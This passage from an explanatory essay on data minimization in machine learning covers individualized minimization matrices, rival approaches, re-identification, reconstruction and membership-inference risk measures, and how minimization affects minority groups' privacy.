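The most obvious objection is that the bank has to ask every customer for everything before it can decide what to remove. Ganesh and colleagues reply that the regulations use "data collection" to mean acquiring data from bodies such as government agencies, which typically involves selecting from a large existing dataset, like census data. They say that collecting data in the field leaves less room to adjust the selection for each individual.

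This reply works for an organisation that buys or receives an existing dataset, and the method could also help a bank decide what to delete from its archive. But it is too narrow as a general reading of the law. South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act, one of the six laws the paper examines, requires organisations to collect information "to the minimum extent necessary", and that wording does not exempt a bank that gathers the information itself. A later poster by Ganesh and colleagues lists minimizing data during collection as an open challenge.

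The matrix also can't be used to decide what to collect from future customers, because $B$ only has rows for existing ones, such as Ana and Ben. A bank that drops the whole location column can remove that question from its form, but dropping only Ben's income and Carla's location gives it no basis for changing the form.

Equating purpose with average performance creates another problem. A 2% loss of accuracy could fall evenly on all customers or almost entirely on a small group, and the constraint would permit both. Ganesh and colleagues raise a related privacy concern. Minimization tends to remove records that resemble the majority, so people in a minority may be more likely to have their data kept.

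As with recommendations, the law doesn't specify how large a loss $\alpha$ may allow. Staab and colleagues distinguish necessity, which concerns the least data that reaches acceptable performance, from proportionality, which requires that any additional exposure bring a meaningful gain. In the bank example, tripling the data from 6.25% to 18.75% of the entries recovers about three points of accuracy. The formula can't determine whether that gain is proportionate, because that is a legal judgment.

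### Rival readings

A 2020 study of recommender systems by Asia Biega and colleagues, *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization*, removed different data for different people before Ganesh and colleagues did. According to Staab and colleagues, that study compared two types of recommender for films and locations and did not test any particular attack on privacy. Ganesh and colleagues acknowledge that such work is individualized but consider it hard to generalize to other kinds of machine learning. They also cite a 2021 legal article by Biega and Michèle Finck, *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems*, for the requirement that an organisation define its performance measure clearly.

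Biega and Finck also co-wrote *Learning to Limit Data Collection via Scaling Laws* (Shanmugam, Diaz and colleagues, 2022), which is about when to stop collecting data. Its starting point is that additional data bring diminishing returns. A scaling law is a formula that predicts how performance improves as the amount of data grows. Suppose a bank's avoidable error halves whenever it quadruples its records. If the error is 8 points with 1,000 customers, it would fall to 4 with 4,000. Removing the next 2 points would take another 12,000 customers, and the bank might reasonably decide not to collect their data.

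This is closer to the ordinary meaning of limiting collection, because the people the bank never asks keep all their data. But it relies on a forecast, and the bank still has to decide how small a gain is too small. Staab and colleagues add that collecting fewer records lowers the risk to the population but not the worst-case risk to an individual, since those who remain in the dataset may be as exposed as before.

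Under both the matrix and the stopping rule, the bank either has a value or doesn't. *From Principle to Practice* (2024), by Staab, Jovanović and two colleagues, instead makes values coarser, for example by replacing an exact age with a range. As the 2025 survey explains, the method builds on earlier work that used the splits of a decision tree as the boundaries between ranges. If a tree separates customers only at ages 30 and 50, the bank needs to know which of the three age groups a customer is in, but not the year of birth. The 2024 version chooses its splits using a joint objective for accuracy and privacy. It also needs fewer exact records to learn from than the earlier method.

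Ganesh and colleagues object that the ranges are the same for everyone, so the method misses differences between individuals. But because the ranges are uniform, the bank can print them on its form once it has learned them from some exact records, and later customers never have to disclose the exact value. Giving each cell of $B$ a third option between keeping and removing could in principle combine individual removal with coarser values. Ganesh and colleagues note that collecting ranges would complicate the optimization further, and the two-option version is already too hard to solve exactly.

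## Does holding less data protect people's privacy?

If a bank removes four-fifths of its customer table, a thief can steal less data but may still be able to work out whose records they are and what the missing entries contained. In their slides, Ganesh and colleagues give the example of a medical table with names, postcodes, ages, genders and a genetic marker for cancer. Even without the names, the table shows that a 27-year-old woman in postcode 117068 has the marker. If a public voter register lists only one such woman, Alice, anyone with both files can tell that she has it.

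### Two measures of a breach

Ganesh and colleagues tested their minimized datasets mainly against an attacker who has stolen the whole table. Re-identification risk (RIR) measures how well the attacker can match the stolen records to known people. For each known person $i$, the attacker ranks the stolen records from the most to the least likely match. If $r_i$ is the rank of the person's true record, then

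$$\text{RIR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{1}{r_i}.$$

Reconstruction risk (RCR) measures how closely the attacker can fill the gaps. It compares each original record $x_i$ with the attacker's version, $x_i^R$:

$$\text{RCR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n e^{-\lVert x_i - x_i^R\rVert_2}.$$

The exponent contains the distance between the two versions, so a perfect reconstruction scores 1 and a poor one scores close to 0. The table below shows both measures for three customers from a larger dataset.

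| Customer | Rank of true record | 1/rank | Reconstruction distance | Reconstruction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Ben | 2 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.37 |
| Carla | 4 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.14 |
| Average | | 0.58 | | 0.50 |

In this example, the attacker's first guess is right only for Ana, so a re-identification risk of 0.58 doesn't mean that the attacker identifies 58% of people. But random guessing among the roughly 2,790 minimized bank records would score only about 0.003, so even a moderate score means that the remaining entries help the attacker a great deal.

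In the experiments, the attacker matches people to records by comparing known details about them with the entries that remain, ignoring the gaps. The attacker reconstructs missing values with the same Gaussian imputation that fills the gaps for training.

### What the attacks found

On the digit images, re-identification risk stayed close to 1 for most algorithms even when only about 20% of the entries remained. An image has 64 pixels, so 20% leaves about 13, and few images have the same shades of grey in all 13. On the bank data, risk followed dataset size more closely, but the dataset still sometimes shrank without a corresponding fall in risk.

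Dropping whole columns protected people poorly on every dataset. Ganesh and colleagues attribute this to columns that can identify someone on their own. The bank data, for example, include the length of a phone call, which can take hundreds of values.

Removing customers at random worked better. Risk fell roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset, because nobody can match a record that no longer exists. But as with collecting fewer records, the people who remain are no safer. If the bank deletes half its customers' records, the average risk is about 0.5, but it is still nearly 1 for the customers who remain and nearly 0 for those who were removed.

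Reconstruction risk remained significant even in the smallest datasets. The digits were easier than the bank records to protect against reconstruction but harder to protect against re-identification. Ganesh and colleagues attribute this to the pixels' greater variance, which makes a record more distinctive but its values harder to guess. The choice of algorithm also involved a trade-off between the two risks. On the bank data, re-identification risk tracked dataset size more closely with the straight-line method than with the other algorithms, but the method had consistently higher reconstruction risks on both datasets.

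The formula may account for part of the difference between digits and bank records. Suppose an attacker misses every value by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance is 0.4 for a bank record with 16 features and 0.8 for an image with 64 pixels, which gives scores of 0.67 and 0.45. The image looks safer even though the attacker guessed each value equally well.

### Attacks on the trained model

In a membership inference attack, the attacker has access only to the trained model and tries to tell whether a person's record was in the original dataset. Ganesh and colleagues found that some minimization algorithms reduced this risk as the dataset shrank, though not in proportion. The risk fell further, at the same accuracy, when they used differentially private training in the search for a minimized dataset. They didn't train the final model this way, so it has no differential privacy guarantee.

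*CoLA* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later study of models trained on a selected subset of records, gives more reason for caution. Its attacker knows the selection method and runs it repeatedly on overlapping batches of candidate records, looking for records that the method chooses consistently. The attack can also help detect records that the developer considered and then discarded. When developers kept 40% of the images, the attack scored 0.82 at distinguishing all the candidates, kept or discarded, from images that were never considered. A standard attack scored 0.55, and guessing scores 0.5. Having been considered can itself be sensitive, for instance in HIV screening or credit pre-approval.

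This attack works only if the selection method makes similar choices each time. It might work better against the straight-line method, which involves no randomness of its own, than against the evolutionary search, whose five runs on the bank data agreed about as often as random selections would.

### How realistic are the attackers?

The re-identification attacker in the 2024 experiments already holds every person's complete original record. In Alice's case, by contrast, the voter register supplied three details and the stolen table added a fourth. The attacker in the bank experiment already knows all 16 features, so they could learn from a match only that the customer was in the table and, if the stolen data included the outcomes, how the customer responded to the telemarketing campaign.

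The remaining entries are also exact copies of the originals, so the true record always matches perfectly. It can rank below first only if another record matches equally well. The test therefore measures how distinctive the remaining entries are, which helps a bank plan for a very well-informed attacker. A thief who knew only a customer's age and job would usually do worse.

Reconstruction risk has a different problem, because an attacker can guess something about a person from population statistics alone. If most customers have similar incomes, the average is a good guess even for someone whose data the bank never held. Ganesh and colleagues acknowledge that these statistics still have some value for reconstruction under heavy minimization. Measuring the risk that comes from holding a person's data would require subtracting the score the attacker could get without any of it.

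The experiments may also understate the privacy risk, since neither attack uses the pattern of which data were removed. The algorithms choose what to remove after seeing the data, so that pattern can reveal information. In the digit images, for example, the search tended to keep different pixels for a 1 than for a 0, so someone who saw only which pixels remained might be able to guess the digit.

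### Adding privacy to the objective

Ganesh and colleagues propose a simple repair. After an algorithm has decided which entries to keep, they give each cell a new score,

$$C_{ij} = B_{ij} + \beta V_{ij},$$

and remove the cells with the lowest scores. Here $B_{ij}$ is 1 for a kept entry and 0 for a removed one, $V_{ij}$ is a privacy score between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets its weight. To reduce re-identification, $V$ is low for columns with many different values, such as phone numbers. To reduce reconstruction, it is low for columns that correlate strongly with others.

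Suppose the phone number column has $V = 0$ and the gender column has $V = 1$. With $\beta = 1.5$, a kept phone number scores 1 and a removed gender entry scores 1.5, so the bank would restore the gender entry and delete the phone number. If $\beta$ is below 1, no removed entry can outscore a kept one, so a bank that keeps the same number of entries ends up with the same table. If $\beta$ is very large, the column scores almost entirely determine which entries are kept, and because those scores are the same for every customer, the method comes close to dropping whole columns.

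On the digits, $\beta = 1.5$ cut re-identification risk by more than half at the same loss of accuracy, but it reduced reconstruction risk less. Raising $\beta$ to 3 gave a worse balance between privacy and accuracy, though still a better one than using no privacy score. Part of the gain may be specific to images, because pixels that are always empty have only one value and so count as the safest to keep. But the bank data showed a similar improvement.

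The repair did not work on the employment data. Ganesh and colleagues suspect that the results depend heavily on $\beta$ and that a more thorough search might find a value that works. If so, an organisation would have to attack its own dataset at several values of $\beta$ to find out whether the repair had helped. The researchers present the repair as evidence that minimization and privacy are compatible, not as a finished method.

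Aslam, Ray and colleagues (2026), in *Only What's Necessary*, build on this work for video surveillance. They reduce footage by skipping frames, removing backgrounds, and blurring or masking what remains. For each setting, they measure how well one model detects unusual events and how well another infers private attributes such as gender and skin tone. They discard any setting that another matches or beats on every measure and choose among the rest. This makes privacy part of the choice from the start. However, they measure detection and privacy on different collections of videos, so a setting that hides faces in one may not hide them as well in the other.

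### What MinDRel's withheld features still reveal

When MinDRel, the algorithm that Tran and Fioretto propose, estimates unrevealed features, it uses the same kind of calculation as the reconstruction attack.

Under the Gaussian assumption, if two features have a correlation of $\rho$, revealing one cuts the variance of the other to $1 - \rho^2$ of its original value, or 36% for a correlation of 0.8. In the loan example, applicant B discloses a location score of 1.0 and keeps income private. If both features again have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, but now have a correlation of 0.8, the bank's estimate of B's income rises from 0 to 0.8, and its standard deviation falls to 0.3. Under the 2023 measure, income still counts as fully withheld.

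Any bank that knew B's location could make this inference, with or without MinDRel. The estimate may also be wrong, whereas a full form would give the bank B's exact income. Withholding the income still gives B some protection, but less than one would expect from the count.

The order of the questions gives the bank no further information. Each choice depends only on the model, the population statistics and the values the bank already knows, so B's hidden income cannot influence it. The brute-force search that Tran and Fioretto use for comparison can leak information this way because it looks at every value before choosing which to disclose. For example, one version might disclose location whenever location alone settles the decision, and otherwise try income. If it disclosed only income for an applicant with B's job score, the bank could infer from that choice that the withheld location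 score was −0.8 or lower.

Someone who knows the model and sees the questions but not the answers can still infer something about the answers. If the form at $\delta = 0$ asks an applicant with B's job score for location and then stops, this observer can infer that the applicant's location score is above −0.8.

### Where an attacker can get in

Whether a method protects anyone also depends on where the attacker gains access. Staab and colleagues distinguish six points of access. The table below shows which of these each of Fioretto's two methods targets, according to the survey.

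| Point of access | What the attacker sees in the hospital example | MinDRel (2023) | Minimization matrix (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of training data | Patients' raw records | No | No |
| Prepared training data | Records ready for the cloud company | No | Yes |
| Collection of inference data | A new patient's measurements | Yes | No |
| Prepared inference data | The measurements sent for a risk score | No | Unclear |
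| Storage | Whatever the hospital keeps | No | Yes |
| Trained model | The model or its outputs | No | No |

The entry is unclear because the survey is inconsistent. For the 2024 method, its table lists prepared training data and storage, but its text lists prepared training and inference data. The table fits the method better, since new applicants still provide every feature.

Holding less data can still protect people's privacy. Staab and colleagues point out that protection at an early stage often carries over to later ones. If a hospital using MinDRel never collects a patient's income, nobody can later steal it from the hospital's storage. Protection at a later stage doesn't extend to earlier ones, so the 2024 method doesn't protect against a dishonest employee who copies the table before minimization.

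The example of B's income shows why Staab and colleagues call counting features a "naïve measure" of privacy risk. They consider simulated attacks more informative but point out several weaknesses. A failed attack gives only a lower bound on the risk, because a better attacker might succeed. For instance, the Gaussian method in the 2024 paper could miss complicated relationships between features that a neural network would find.

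Privacy law also protects individuals, and a low average risk doesn't guarantee that each person's risk is low. A score that combines several features is hard to interpret, because a guess at a yes-or-no attribute is right about half the time, while someone's exact age is much harder to guess. Staab and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the reconstruction rate for each attribute as well as the total. A bank can't tell from the single distance in the 2024 formula whether an attacker recovered a customer's income or something trivial.

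The survey found no standard way to evaluate data minimization. Researchers have not agreed on measures of usefulness, privacy or fairness, or on common datasets for comparing methods. MinDRel's 5% data leakage therefore can't be compared with the 2024 paper's re-identification risks, and a regulator can't tell from either which method protects people better.

### Does minimization leave minorities more exposed?

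Ganesh and colleagues warn that minimization may keep more of minorities' data, because a model can do without many of a thousand similar records but may need nearly all the records of a small group with a different pattern. For this they cite the 2020 recommender study by Biega and colleagues, whose slightly different argument is about how much information people have to provide, not whose records are stored. Biega and colleagues call it "plausible" that members of minorities would have to provide more features to get service of comparable quality. Tran and Fioretto leave unequal effects of this kind to future work.

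An experiment in Zhao and Zhang's *Does Training with Synthetic Data Truly Protect Privacy?* (2025) supports part of the first concern. They reduced a training set of small photographs to 20,000 images and attacked the resulting models with membership inference. They used mislabelled images to represent the most vulnerable records, because models tend to memorize examples that don't fit the general pattern. Random selection kept about 40% of these images, while a method that favours images the model repeatedly forgets during training kept 74%. The second method produced a more accurate model (92.57% against 90.56%) but with significantly higher privacy leakage.

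Some images that were very safe in the full dataset also became much more exposed in the smaller one. Staab and colleagues suggest this could happen when developers reduce the dataset but not the amount of training, because the model then processes each remaining record more often and may memorize it. If the bank deletes some customers' records, the customers whose records it keeps could therefore be worse off.

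Removing the exposed records can make a model less accurate for minority groups. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) reports this effect for a defence that filters out training records prone to memorization. The experiment used coloured digit images with a majority and a minority group in each class, and the defence removed more minority images. To compare the groups without the defence, the researchers planted a test record in each and used an attack to estimate a lower bound on $\varepsilon$, the privacy loss in the definition of differential privacy. The bound was 1.145 for the minority record and 0.043 for the majority one, which means that including the record could change the probability of some result by a factor of at least 3.1 and at least 1.04, respectively.

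Ganesh and colleagues feared that keeping minorities' records in the dataset would expose them, but here those records are removed and the model works less well for minorities. The outcome depends on whether the method selects records for accuracy or for privacy. Staab and colleagues describe the second problem in data publishing, where suppressing rare records can bias the data against underrepresented groups.

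These experiments use images and remove whole records, so they don't directly test individualized minimization of a table about people. In *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs*, Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues (2026) compared groups of people but didn't minimize any data. They ran membership inference attacks separately on subgroups in widely used datasets and found differences in risk that didn't show in the overall averages. Differential privacy reliably reduced the risk, but for some groups, often underrepresented ones, it lowered the model's accuracy nearly to the level of random guessing.
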